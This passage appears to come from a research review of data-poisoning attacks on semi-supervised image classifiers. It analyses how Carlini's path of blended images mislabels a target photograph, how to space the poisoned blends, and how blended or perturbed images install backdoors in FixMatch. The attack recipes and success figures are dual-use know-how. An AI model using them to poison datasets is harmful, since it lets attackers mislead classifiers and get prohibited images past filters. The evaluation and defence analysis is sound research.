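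This test confounds accuracy with length of training, a problem Carlini doesn't discuss. Cutting the number of training steps lowers accuracy, but it also gives the label less time to spread along the path to the target, which is how he explains the lower success rate of the 1,600 shortened runs. A model stopped early could resist the attack because the label hadn't yet reached the target, even if accuracy had no effect. A better test would lower accuracy without shortening training, for instance by changing only the size of the network.

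Carlini also worries that he may have unintentionally fitted the attack to recent methods, since he developed it mainly on them. He thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple. That is a fair reply for the very large gap between old and new methods, but it is less convincing for the differences among the new ones. Carlini chose the spacing of the blends by testing eleven options on FixMatch with CIFAR-10 and 40 labels, and used the best one against every method. At 0.1% poisoning, FixMatch gave the target the desired label in 20 of 24 runs and MixMatch in 13 of 24. Some of that difference could come from using a spacing that suits FixMatch. MixMatch also trains on its own blends, with labels blended to match, which might interfere with an attack that needs each poisoned blend to take a single label.

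The SVHN results, which Carlini offers as further support, agree with the others. Over the three poisoning rates, the attack succeeded in 22 of 24 runs against FixMatch and 14 of 24 against MixMatch. (His text gives 20 and 15, which are the totals from the table on numbers of labels.) But in his experiments without a known labeled image, described below, the attack succeeded almost equally often against all three methods, in 15 of 32 runs against FixMatch and 13 of 32 against each of the other two.

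Extra labels raise accuracy but tend to reduce vulnerability, which seems to conflict with the pattern that more accurate methods are more vulnerable. Carlini reconciles the two by distinguishing the method from the model. He suspects that better methods extract more "meaning" from the unlabeled data, including the poisoned examples. Extra labels improve a model in another way, by giving it correct answers that it would otherwise have to guess. On this view, vulnerability depends on how much the model relies on its own guesses rather than on its accuracy. In 2021, the methods that relied on those guesses most successfully were also the most accurate.

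Later work somewhat supports this idea, but offers less support for the simpler claim about accuracy. *Phantom* (Knauer, Rieger and colleagues, 2024) attacked the same three methods but aimed to lower accuracy on all inputs. Its poisoned images are ordinary photographs with faint copies of two labeled images laid over them. Early in training, the model has fit its few labeled images so closely that a faint copy is enough for it to give the photograph that image's label. It then trains on the whole photograph with the wrong label.

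Without an attack, FixMatch reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, UDA 80% and MixMatch 75%. With 0.1% of the unlabeled images poisoned, FixMatch lost 11 points, UDA 6 and MixMatch 2, as Carlini's claim that more accurate methods are more vulnerable would predict. At 5%, however, FixMatch lost the least, 5 points against 11 for UDA and 10 for MixMatch. Oddly, FixMatch lost less with fifty times as much poison, and the variation between repeated runs, which Knauer and colleagues put at 2.6 points on average, doesn't obviously explain this.

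In tests with no attacker, too, more accurate methods aren't always more sensitive to bad data. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) measured accuracy as more of the unlabeled images came from classes that the model isn't supposed to learn. FixMatch fell from 44% accuracy to 18%. Pseudo Labels and the Pi Model, which also resisted Carlini's attack, lost less than one point each. But three of FixMatch's successors, which were at least as accurate as FixMatch on clean data, also lost less than it did. FlexMatch lost 13 points, FreeMatch 10 and SoftMatch 5. The stray images weren't an attack and didn't form a path towards a target, but the results are still a reason to doubt that each more accurate method must be easier to mislead than the last.

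### Attacks without a known labeled image

All the success rates so far are for attackers who know one of the victim's labeled images and can start the path there. Without such an image, a simple path rarely gives the target the desired label. In Carlini's remedy, the attacker picks an image x′ of the desired class that the victim hasn't labeled and connects it to the target as before. The attacker then picks more images and connects each of them to x′ with its own path of blends. These extra connections make x′ more likely to get the desired label, which can then spread to the target.

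Without a known labeled image, the attack works about half the time and needs many more poisoned images. Across three methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it succeeded in 17 of 48 runs (35%) at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and in 24 of 48 (50%) at 1%. With a known labeled image, it succeeded in 43 of 48 runs (90%) at 0.5% on the same six combinations of method and dataset. The 1% rate, the highest Carlini allows the attacker, means poisoning 500 unlabeled images on CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 on SVHN.

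In every one of these runs, however, the model mislabeled the target image. An attacker trying to get a prohibited photograph past a filter may not care which permitted class the model chooses. For that purpose, the attack worked every time, without any knowledge of the labeled data.

An attacker who doesn't know which images are labeled can guess, because many people take their labeled images from public datasets. Knauer and colleagues tested their own attack with guesses that were only 10% right and covered 10% of the labeled set. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy still fell by about 5 points for all three methods, compared with 5 to 11 points when the attacker knew the labeled images.

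Guessing which images are labeled should be riskier for an attack on a single image than for one whose poisoned photographs each work independently. When they work independently, a wrong guess wastes one photograph, but a path of blends has only one source, so a wrong guess means the whole path starts from an unlabeled image. The attacker could build several paths from different guesses, but dividing the blends among them weakens each path. Nobody seems to have measured whether one path or several works better when the sources are uncertain.

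### Generated blends and known weights

Linear blends of two images look unnatural, and a simple test for images that lie on a line can detect them. Carlini therefore tried interpolating with a generative network instead, using a DC-GAN pretrained to generate CIFAR-10 images. This version of the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs at a poisoning rate of 1%.

He calls this slightly worse than the straight blend and blames the less direct path. But ten runs are too few to show such a small difference, and he doesn't report the straight blend at 1%. The closest comparison is FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, where all 8 attacks succeeded. A more important difference is that the generated path used ten times as many images as the basic attack at 0.1%. Without results at lower rates, we can't tell how much extra poison a natural-looking path requires. The attacker also needs a generator that can reproduce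 the kind of image in the victim's dataset. This was an obstacle in 2021, especially for large photographs, but image generators have improved a lot since.

In Carlini's other extension, the victim starts from an existing model whose weights the attacker knows, and the source is a slightly altered copy of the target. The attacker put the blends into the half of the unlabeled data that the model hadn't yet seen. The blends made up 0.1% of the unlabeled set, and 8 of 10 attacks succeeded.

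This variant succeeded at the same rate as the basic attack on FixMatch and CIFAR-10, in 7 of 8 runs, although Carlini describes it as even more effective. It is faster because the label has so little distance to spread, so stopping training early would be a weaker defence. The attacker also no longer needs one of the victim's labeled images, because the existing model already gives the source the desired label. As long as the change is small, the images along the path would all look like the target, with no visible double exposure.

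It is unclear how far this carries over to current practice. The model in Carlini's test could already sort images into the victim's ten classes. Anyone can download the weights of CLIP or DINOv2, which may help an attacker, but DINOv2 outputs only a feature vector for each image and assigns no class until someone trains a classifier on top of it. An attacker would have to train a substitute classifier, and its mistakes might not match those of the victim's.

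### Newer learning methods

There seems to be no independent replication of the main experiment in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset* (USENIX Security 2021), and no published test of its targeted attack on FlexMatch, FreeMatch, SoftMatch or a method built on a foundation model. Later research has mostly studied backdoors. Connor and Emanuele, and Shejwalkar and colleagues, designed new ones, and *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) proposes a defence against them. This work confirms that attackers can exploit unlabeled data, but it can't confirm the targeted attack's success rates on single images.

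The closest thing to a replication is a side experiment by Knauer and colleagues. They wrote their own version of the blending attack, with the spacing Carlini recommends, and used it against UDA on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the unlabeled images poisoned. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 79.6% without the attack. They call the attack ineffective, which is true for their goal of lowering overall accuracy, but Carlini designed his attack to leave overall accuracy unchanged. They don't report how many target images got the desired label, the only figure that would be relevant to his result.

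The attack could work better or worse on newer methods. FlexMatch lowers the confidence threshold for hard classes, so blends on the way to such a class could start to count earlier and carry the label further. The lower threshold could also let blends in the middle of the path take an unrelated label first. SoftMatch gives an uncertain pseudo-label a small weight instead of ignoring it, so a blend just beyond the last confident one would already have some influence. These methods all use confidence in some form to decide how much an unlabeled image should count, but *C-Score* (2026) warns that confidence can stop being a reliable sign of a good pseudo-label once the unlabeled data no longer resembles the labeled data.

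When semi-supervised learning starts from a foundation model, much of the accuracy comes from earlier training on other data. If Carlini is right that vulnerability comes from relying on guesses, this should help the victim as extra labels would, because the model has less to learn from the unlabeled set. A model that can already distinguish deer from birds may give the target a confident, correct pseudo-label in the first epoch, before any wrong label spreads. However, extra labels did not protect FixMatch, so starting from a foundation model may not help either. Methods that leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a small classifier on top would also need much less compute than the 2021 experiment, which would allow hundreds of runs per setting instead of eight.

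## How does the spacing of the poisoned images affect success?

When the attacker adds only about 50 images, their spacing along the interpolation path can determine whether the attack works. In Carlini's tests of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the unlabeled set poisoned, the best spacing succeeded in 7 of 8 runs and the worst failed in all 8. With 250 images, nearly every spacing worked.

Spacing the blend ratios also spaces the images themselves. On a straight blend, the distance between two images is proportional to the difference between their ratios α and β:

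‖x_α − x_β‖ = |α − β| · ‖x* − x′‖

Two blends whose ratios are 0.02 apart therefore differ by 2% of the distance between the bird and the deer, wherever they lie on the path. If two photographs are twice as far apart, 50 blends between them leave gaps twice as wide. This might be one reason why some pairs of images are harder to attack than others, though Carlini doesn't report testing it.

### Density functions

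A density function ρ(x) sets how many poisoned images fall in each part of the path. Here x stands for a blend ratio and not for an image. The constant function ρ(x) = 1 favours no part of the path, while ρ(x) = x puts few images near the source and many near the target. Only the shape of the function matters, so the attacker first rescales it to make the area under it equal to 1:

ρ̂(x) = ρ(x) / ∫₀¹ ρ(t) dt

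The attacker then draws blend ratios at random. The chance that a ratio falls between p and q is the area under the rescaled function between those points:

Pr[p < α < q] = ∫_p^q ρ̂(x) dx

The two ends of the path are exceptions, because the attacker always includes the source at α = 0 and the target at α = 1.

Carlini uses ρ(x) = 1.5 − x in nearly all his experiments. The area under this function is already 1, so it needs no rescaling. It falls from 1.5 at the source to 0.5 at the target, which makes the images three times as dense at the source. The result is the same as drawing half of the images evenly and the other half from 1 − x. To draw a ratio, a program can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

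α = 1.5 − √(2.25 − 2u)

Setting u = 0.5 gives α = 0.38, so on average half of the images lie in the first 38% of the path.

The area over any stretch of the path, multiplied by the number of images, also gives the expected number of images there. Under 1.5 − x, the area over the last tenth of the path is 0.055, so an attacker who draws 50 ratios can expect 2.75 of them there. The function (1 − x)² has an area of 1/3, so it is rescaled to 3(1 − x)². Its area over the last tenth is then 0.1³, or 0.001, and the expected number of images falls to 0.05. About 19 attacks in 20 would have no images in that stretch except the target itself.

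### Eleven functions compared

Carlini tried eleven density functions on FixMatch with CIFAR-10 and 40 labels, with eight runs for each function at each of three poisoning rates (about 50, 100 and 250 images). The table shows the number of successful runs and the expected number of images in the first and last tenths of the path when the attacker draws 50, not counting the two fixed ends.

| Density function | First tenth | Last tenth | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
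|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − x | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 − x | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| (1 − x)² + 0.5 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 (uniform) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x² + (1 − x)² | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| √(1 − x) | 7.3 | 1.6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| x⁴ + (1 − x)⁴ | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| x | 0.5 | 9.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| φ(x + 0.3) | unclear | unclear | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| φ(x + 0.5) | unclear | unclear | 1 | 5 | 7 |
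| (1 − x)² | 13.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| All runs | | | 37 of 88 | 64 of 88 | 82 of 88 |

The paper never defines φ, so the expected counts for those two functions are unclear.

The success rate, averaged over all eleven functions, rises from 42% to 73% and then to 93% as the attacker adds more images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% (250 images), attacks using even the worst functions succeed in 6 of 8 runs, so an attacker who can upload that many images has little need to plan their spacing.

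### Where the paths break

Carlini used the density function (1 − x)² in the runs described earlier, where the label stopped at about α = 0.9 because too few images were near the target. With 50 images, the last blend before the target typically sits at about α = 0.76, which leaves a gap of 0.24, and no runs succeeded. The typical gap shrinks to 0.19 with 100 images, where three runs succeeded, and to 0.14 with 250, where seven did.

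The function x has the opposite problem, with only about 3 of 50 images in the first quarter of the path and 22 in the last. The label usually stalls near the source, but in every run where it got past α = 0.25, it went on to reach the target. This makes sense because the images become denser closer to the target. The 22 images near the target may also hurt the attack early in training. They look like deer, so the model probably labels them "deer" before the "bird" label reaches them, which would reinforce the target's correct label.

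Leaving too few images in the middle of the path could also reduce success, but the measured difference is too small to show this. The function x⁴ + (1 − x)⁴ concentrates images near both ends and leaves about 3 of 50 in the middle fifth of the path, compared with 10 under uniform spacing. At the lowest poisoning rate, it succeeded in 3 of 8 runs, and uniform spacing succeeded in 4 of 8.

Two other comparisons in the table are more informative because each changes only one feature of the spacing. Adding 0.5 to (1 − x)² still concentrates images near the source but ensures that some fall near the target, with about 3 of 50 in the last tenth of the path. Success at the 0.1% rate rises from 0 of 8 runs to 5 of 8. The functions x and 1 − x produce the same gaps in reverse order. Over the three rates, 1 − x, which is dense near the source, succeeded in 21 of 24 runs, while x, which is dense near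 the target, succeeded in 13 of 24. Sparse spacing therefore seems to hurt the attack more near the source, where the label has only just begun to spread.

Gap width can't be the whole explanation, however. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, (1 − x)² spacing succeeded in 7 of 8 runs despite a typical final gap of 0.14. At 0.1%, uniform spacing succeeded in only 4 of 8, although its widest gap is typically about 0.09. The model also trains on poisoned images more often at the higher rate. An average FixMatch step includes about 2.2 of them at 0.5%, compared with 0.45 at 0.1%. This extra training may help the label spread across a gap that would otherwise stop it.

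### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison clearly shows that some spacings are bad, but not that 1.5 − x is the best. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if two spacings were equally good. This probability is about 0.001 for 7 of 8 successes against 0 of 8. For 7 of 8 against the 4 of 8 of uniform spacing, it is about 0.28, so that gap could easily be chance.

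Fisher's test treats all the runs as independent, but Carlini used the same eight pairs of images throughout the table, so comparing the spacings pair by pair could be more sensitive. He doesn't report which pairs succeeded. At best for 1.5 − x, it worked on all four pairs where uniform spacing worked, plus three more, and even then the p-value would be 0.25. Pooled over the three poisoning rates, 1.5 − x succeeded in 23 of 24 runs and uniform spacing in 18 of 24, which gives a p-value of about 0.10.

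The best of eleven results also tends to be a lucky one. If the top five functions in the table all had a true success rate of 62.5% (their average) with 0.1% of the data poisoned, at least one would still score 7 or 8 out of 8 about half the time.

Other experiments suggest that the high score for 1.5 − x wasn't just luck. When Carlini gave FixMatch 250 or 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the attack with this spacing again succeeded in 7 of 8 runs with each number of labels. But he didn't repeat those experiments with uniform spacing, so they don't show that 1.5 − x works better than uniform spacing.

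The result for √(1 − x) suggests that the table is noisy. This function lies between uniform spacing and 1 − x, so we would expect its success rate to lie between theirs. But it succeeded in 15 of 24 runs over the three rates, compared with 18 for uniform spacing and 21 for 1 − x. This is probably due to chance.

The two φ functions are harder to interpret. In statistics, φ usually means the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. With that curve, φ(x + 0.5) would put 7.1 of 50 images in the first tenth and 2.9 in the last, almost exactly like 1.5 − x, yet φ(x + 0.5) succeeded in one run and 1.5 − x in seven. Carlini more likely used a narrower bell curve, which would leave few images near the target. A narrower curve would also fit the better results for φ(x + 0.3), since that function would fall less steeply.

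An attacker can therefore be fairly confident about not leaving either end of the interpolation path nearly empty, and somewhat confident about placing more images near the source. Choosing among the more sensible density functions would take more runs. If the true success rates of 1.5 − x and uniform spacing were 7/8 and 4/8, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 25 to 30 runs of each, or a little over 1,000 GPU-hours at Carlini's speed.

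Random draws can leave a wide gap by chance, even under a good density function. An attacker could avoid this by using evenly spaced values of u in the formula for α, which would keep the overall shape of 1.5 − x. Carlini's table doesn't test this simple improvement.

### The failed search for an optimum

The eleven functions came from trial and error. As the class notes by Abascal and Chaudhari (2021), *CY 7790, Lecture 10*, also record, Carlini first tried to work out the best spacing analytically. Carlini describes three attempts:

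1. He repeatedly trained classifiers and used binary search to find where on the path to insert the next image.
2. He started with a dense path of 500 images and removed images for as long as the attack still worked.
3. He tried to compute the largest distance ε at which training on one image still raises the model's confidence on another. If ε were a fixed number, the attacker could place images just under ε apart and use as few as possible.

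All three failed because the effect of one poisoned image depends on which others are present. The searches often ended with paths that needed more images than constant spacing did.

The toy example from earlier, in which a label can cross only gaps narrower than 0.05, shows how this can happen. If the search starts with 75 evenly spaced points and removes every second one, the remaining 37 are about 0.026 apart, and the label still reaches the target. Removing any one of them would leave a gap of about 0.053, which is too wide, so the search stops at 37. Twenty evenly spaced points would be enough, but the search can't find that arrangement because it would have to move many points at once, and it can only remove them.

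Building a path by adding points is no easier. The target's label changes only when the last of the 20 needed points is added, so a search that scores each new point by its effect on the target would get no guidance until the path was almost complete.

In real training, the outcome varies from run to run, so a search may keep an image that the attack doesn't need or remove one that it does. The search is also slow. Cutting a path from 500 images to 50 by removing one at a time would take at least 450 training runs for one pair of photographs, or 9,000 GPU-hours at FixMatch's full training length.

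Researchers who study ordinary supervised learning face a related problem when they try to find the group of training examples that affects a prediction most. A common shortcut is to score each example separately and pick those with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can fail even in linear regression, where the calculations are exact. One of their results concerns identical copies. If the training set contains c copies of an example, then

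(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h, called the leverage, measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted model towards itself, and ch is less than 1. With two copies and h = 0.4, the ratio is 1.2/0.2, so removing both has six times the effect of removing one. If only one copy is removed, the other preserves most of their combined effect on the model, so each looks unimportant when tested alone.

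Neighbouring blends are nearly identical, so a similar effect is likely on Carlini's path. Removing one of two close blends would change little, but removing both could open a gap that stops the label from spreading. Hu and colleagues find that recalculating the scores after every removal only partly solves the problem. In his second attempt, Carlini also retested the attack as he removed images, but he still got stuck.

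A newer method, from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much the effects of each pair of examples overlap and corrects the group's score accordingly. For binary logistic regression, a simple two-class model, the paper shows that two similar examples are partly redundant if they have the same label but add to each other's effect if they have different labels. On six combinations of dataset and model, the method's estimates matched actual retraining much better than simple sums did.

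Even this correction would be difficult to apply to the attack, because it assumes that every example has a fixed label. The label of a poisoned blend depends on the blends before it. If one is missing, the next might get the label "deer" instead of "bird" and work against the attack. A method for choosing the best spacing would have to predict these label changes throughout training.

### A comparison with harmless step-by-step training

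Gradual domain adaptation uses intermediate steps to help a model adapt. For example, a model might first learn from labeled pictures of upright digits, then train on unlabeled pictures of digits rotated further and further. At each step, it predicts labels for the next set of pictures and trains on those predictions. Choosing the intermediate sets is like choosing the blends on Carlini's path, except that the goal here is to keep the labels correct.

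He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove an upper limit on the final error. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

ε_T ≤ ε_0 + O(TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT))

Here ε_0 is the error on the original data, T is the number of steps, n is the number of images at each step, and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring sets, so TΔ is the total length of the path. He et al. conclude that the intermediate sets should lie evenly along the shortest path between the two ends. When each end is a single image, the shortest path under their definition is the straight blend that Carlini uses.

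This supports a direct path but doesn't favor any particular spacing along it, because the total length is the same for any set of points placed in order along the shortest path. The formula therefore gives uniform spacing and 1.5 − x the same score.

The best spacing may also differ between the two settings because they train differently. In gradual adaptation, the model works through the steps in order, with many images at each step. FixMatch trains on the whole path at once, along with thousands of real deer photographs that support the correct label at the target end. The attacker has to establish the desired label at the source before it competes with the correct one, which may be why it helps to put more images there.

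### One path or several

Dividing a fixed number of images among several paths to the same target widens the gaps between them, as in the toy example. Carlini always got better results from one path, but he gives no figures for this experiment.

But wider gaps may not fully explain why one path always did better. Under uniform spacing, one path of 50 images succeeded in half of the runs. If two such paths to the same target worked independently, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, the same rate that a single uniform path of 100 images achieved. By the same calculation, two paths should do slightly better than one under the function x, at 61% against 50%. The measured rates come from only eight runs each, but they suggest that splitting the images should at least sometimes work about as well as using one path.

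This calculation is probably wrong to assume that the paths succeed or fail independently. All the paths end at the same photograph, so a target that is hard to poison from one source may be hard to poison from the others too. A failed path could also interfere with a successful one. If the "bird" label stops spreading partway along the first path, the remaining blends on it look like deer and may get confident "deer" labels. Because these blends are close to the target, they would strengthen its correct label just as "bird" arrives along the second path. This would explain why a second path isn't a useful backup, but Carlini doesn't test this explanation.

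Connor and Emanuele's backdoor attack uses one blend ratio for all its poisoned images, so there is no path along which to space them.

### Noise and repeated images

Carlini also tried adding random noise to every blend. Digital images store brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two blends with almost the same α can become identical after rounding. He hoped the noise would help by making the images more varied. Small amounts made no difference, and larger amounts made the attack worse.

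A rough calculation suggests there was hardly any duplication to fix. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the source and target differ by 80 brightness levels in each value, two blends will usually be identical only when their α values are within about 0.000004 of each other. With 50 randomly placed images, about one attack in a hundred would contain an identical pair.

Noise can weaken the attack, which depends on neighbouring images being close together. In the same example, neighbouring blends that are 0.02 apart in α differ by 1.6 levels at each colour value. Adding separate noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels to both images raises the typical difference to 5.9 levels. The noise would be hard to see, but the two images would be almost four times as far apart.

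Duplicates still helped, because the model trains on a repeated image more often. Carlini compared two copies with one, but didn't report whether a second copy helps more than a new blend placed between two existing ones. A new blend would also give the model more training on that part of the path, and it would narrow a gap. So the comparison doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number of uploads should use them on copies.

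## Can blended images install a backdoor?

Blended images can install a backdoor in FixMatch. Connor and Emanuele blended images of the desired class with images of other classes, put the same trigger on every blend, and got consistently high success rates at a blend ratio of 0.4. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead used paths like Carlini's, blending from clean images to copies with a trigger, and their attack mostly failed.

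A backdoor is harder to install than a wrong label for one photograph. Carlini's attack succeeds once the label reaches the target image, but a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen. The poisoned images must therefore both get the desired pseudo-label and lead the model to link that label to the trigger. These requirements conflict. A clear photograph of a bird with a trigger will easily get the label "bird", but the model can predict that label from the bird and learn little about the trigger.

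### Blend first, then add the trigger

Connor and Emanuele's attacker blends an image of the desired class with an image of another class, using the same formula as Carlini. The attacker then adds the trigger, a small pattern in each of the four corners. The trigger keeps its full strength at every blend ratio because it is added after blending.

A pattern in every corner helps the trigger survive FixMatch's random alterations. Flipping the image horizontally still leaves a pattern in every corner. A diagonal shift can push up to three of the patterns partly or wholly out of the frame, but the fourth stays. The strong alterations also blank out a patch, which usually misses at least one corner.

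Connor and Emanuele tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. They trained FixMatch for 100,000 steps, half as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues used in their main experiments. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the labeled images.

### The share and entropy of the pseudo-labels

The blend ratio controls how the model labels the poisoned images as a group. Connor and Emanuele describe this with two numbers. One is the share of poisoned images whose pseudo-label is the desired class. The other is the entropy of the pseudo-labels, which measures how widely they are spread over the classes:

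H = −Σ r_c · ln r_c

Here r_c is the share of poisoned images with pseudo-label c. Entropy is zero if all the images get the same label and reaches its maximum, ln 10 (about 2.30), if ten classes get equal shares. The table gives invented examples for an attacker whose desired label is "bird".

| Pseudo-labels of the poisoned images | Share of "bird" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All "bird" | 100% | 0 |
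| 82% "bird", 2% for each other class | 82% | 0.87 |
| 55% "bird", 45% "deer" | 55% | 0.69 |
| 55% "bird", 5% for each other class | 55% | 1.68 |
| 10% for each class | 10% | 2.30 |

As α grows, the share falls and the entropy rises, because the second images come from many classes.

The two middle cases show that the share of poisoned images labeled "bird" doesn't alone determine how clearly the trigger indicates a bird. In both cases, that share is 55%. If all the other poisoned images are labeled "deer", the trigger also becomes a fairly good sign of a deer. If the others are spread over nine classes, "bird" is the only label that is more common among images with the trigger than among ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where each class makes up 10%. The trigger can therefore still indicate "bird" when many of the poisoned images get the wrong label, as long as the wrong labels are spread over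 many classes.

In their own FixMatch experiment, Shejwalkar and colleagues used a less precise measure, the average class number of the pseudo-labels. It approached 7, the number for "horse", their desired label. But pseudo-labels split evenly between "dog" (5) and "truck" (9) would also average 7. The share and the entropy together would distinguish these cases.

### How often the attacks worked

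Connor and Emanuele tried three blend ratios and also adversarial perturbations, small computed changes that make an image's true class harder for a model to recognise. Both attacks use images from the desired class and add the same trigger, so the unperturbed images also serve as the α = 0 case.

| Change to the image before adding the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7% on average |
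| Blend, α = 0.2 | High on average, but uneven across desired classes |
| Blend, α = 0.4 | Consistently high |
| Blend, α = 0.6 | The attack fails |
| Perturbation of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 | 93.6% on average |

The paper shows the blend results only in a graph, so the table has no exact averages for them. The graph still clearly shows that some ambiguity in the images helps the attack but too much ruins it. The perturbation reduces the share of triggered test images on which the backdoor fails from 26.3% to 6.4%.

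The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, an average success rate of up to 96.9%, but the text doesn't name the attack that reached it. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* (Connor and Emanuele, 2023) repeats the figure and attributes it to FixMatch, also without naming the attack. The figure is higher than both averages the text gives for perturbations, so it may belong to the blends at 0.4, but this is a guess.

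Connor and Emanuele varied the poisoning rate only for the perturbation attack, which failed when less than 0.6% of the training data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10 that is about 300 images, six times as many as Carlini's attack needs at its lowest rate. The minimum rate for blended images could be higher or lower.

Blended images are easier for an attacker to make than perturbed ones, because blending takes only two photographs and a line of arithmetic. Computing perturbations takes a model, and Connor and Emanuele's attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so has to use a substitute. However, 300 blended images would be easier to spot than perturbations of 8 brightness levels, which are hard to see.

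### Why ambiguous images strengthen the trigger

Connor and Emanuele's explanation is that a model relies more on the trigger when the rest of the image is a poor guide to the label. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the model computes a score for "bird" by adding a contribution from the picture and a contribution w from the trigger. If the pseudo-label is "bird" and the model gives the strongly altered copy a probability p for "bird", the loss is −ln p, and one training step changes w in proportion to

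1 − p

The step strengthens the trigger in proportion to 1 − p. For an ordinary bird photograph, p might be 0.95, which gives 0.05. For a blend of a bird and a truck, p might be 0.60, which gives 0.40, eight times as much. The step also changes how the model responds to the picture, but the second photograph varies, with a truck in one blend and a frog in the next. The changes to w accumulate because the trigger is the same in every blend.

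A real network doesn't keep the picture and the trigger in separate terms, but the calculation still suggests what makes a good poisoned image for FixMatch. Its weakly altered copy has to be clear enough to pass the 0.95 confidence threshold with the desired label, while its strongly altered copy should be hard to recognise without the trigger.

This may be why a ratio of 0.2 works for some desired classes and not others. If the model recognises a class very easily, a faint second photograph would hardly lower p, and the trigger would gain little. A ratio of 0.4 might lower p enough for every class. Connor and Emanuele's results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

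Shejwalkar and colleagues put a grid-shaped trigger on unblended images and tried each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the desired label. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded about 65% of the time for frogs and ships, although the model classified ordinary images of both very accurately. They suspect that these classes are so simple to learn that the model ignores the trigger. The attack also did worse for birds and cats, which the model classified with only 72% and 65% accuracy, because fewer poisoned images got the desired pseudo-label. A backdoor therefore seems to work best when the model recognises the desired class reliably but not too easily.

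Birds and cats were the *best* desired labels in Carlini's attack on single images, with success in about 85% of runs. The two attacks depend on the desired class differently because Carlini's path starts from an image with a real label, so the model doesn't have to recognise the class by itself. A backdoor attacker who controls only unlabeled images has to wait until the model has learned to recognise it. Carlini used only four source images per class, though, so the contrast may be partly due to chance.

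### The tipping point

Connor and Emanuele found a tipping point during training at which the backdoor takes hold. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports that the success of such attacks rises most sharply within the first 5,000 steps. In the runs Shejwalkar and colleagues tracked, the model first assigned the desired pseudo-label to the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate rose after a delay.

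The confidence threshold can explain why the change is abrupt. Suppose the model gives a blend a probability of 0.90 for "bird" and "truck" is the only alternative. This is below the threshold of 0.95, so the model doesn't train on the blend. But it does train on clearer blends, which strengthens the trigger. If this adds 1 to the first blend's score for "bird", its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and the model starts training on it too. This strengthens the trigger further, so even less clear blends pass the threshold, and the cycle repeats.

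Carlini's attack spreads the label along a path of blended images, each of which looks almost identical to the next. The poisoned images in the backdoor attack may share only the trigger, so the label spreads through that. Once the trigger is strong enough to spread the label among the poisoned images, it can also spread it to a triggered photograph the model has never seen.

The process needs enough clear images to start, which would explain why the attack fails at low poisoning rates. If FixMatch uses its standard batch of 448 unlabeled images, a step contains on average 2.7 poisoned images at a rate of 0.6%, and only 0.9 at 0.2%. At 0.2%, training strengthens the trigger a third as often, while the model is also learning to recognise birds without it. By the time the trigger could help, the model may already be so confident about the poisoned images that p is close to 1 and further training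 has little effect on w.

### How too much ambiguity defeats the attack

At a blend ratio of 0.6, the image of the other class has more weight than the image of the desired class. Suppose the model gives such a blend a probability of 0.20 for "bird". In the two-class example, the trigger would have to add about 4.3 to the score for the blend to pass the threshold as a bird. Until then, the blend has no effect unless the model is confident that it shows a truck, in which case it gets the pseudo-label "truck" and links the trigger to trucks. Blends with other classes link the trigger to frogs, ships and so on. If too few poisoned images are labeled "bird" at the start, the trigger never becomes a useful predictor of any class.

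On Carlini's path, by contrast, a blend at α = 0.6 often gets the desired label because the model has already given that label to the preceding blend. Connor and Emanuele's blends have no such neighbours, so the model has to classify enough of them as birds without that help.

The point of failure lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Three ratios are too few to show whether it is at 0.5, where the two photographs have equal weight. Some images also dominate a blend more than others. For example, a bright red truck may still be the most recognisable thing in the picture at a ratio of 0.4.

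Shejwalkar and colleagues found evidence that conflicting labels weaken a trigger. As they added more images with their grid trigger, the attack's success rate first rose and then fell. It was high when these images made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of the training data, and lower at 0.5%. They attribute the fall to arbitrary pseudo-labels on some of the extra images, which tied the trigger to several classes.

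But 0.5% is still below the minimum that Connor and Emanuele found for their perturbation attack, so the ranges in which the two attacks are known to work don't overlap. The studies used different triggers, and Shejwalkar and colleagues trained FixMatch for only 50,000 steps in this test. A grid that covers the whole image may also make the animal harder to recognize than four small corner patterns do. None of this fully explains why adding poisoned images would worsen their labels, and Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain it either.

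*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* uses conflicting labels as a defence. In the later part of training, its program blends unlabeled images that have confident pseudo-labels with images from the labeled set, and gives the labeled image at least half the weight. If a triggered image with the pseudo-label "bird" has a weight of 0.3 and a labeled horse has 0.7, the model learns to predict 70% horse and 30% bird for the blend, although the trigger is still faintly visible. Over many blends, the trigger appears with every class.

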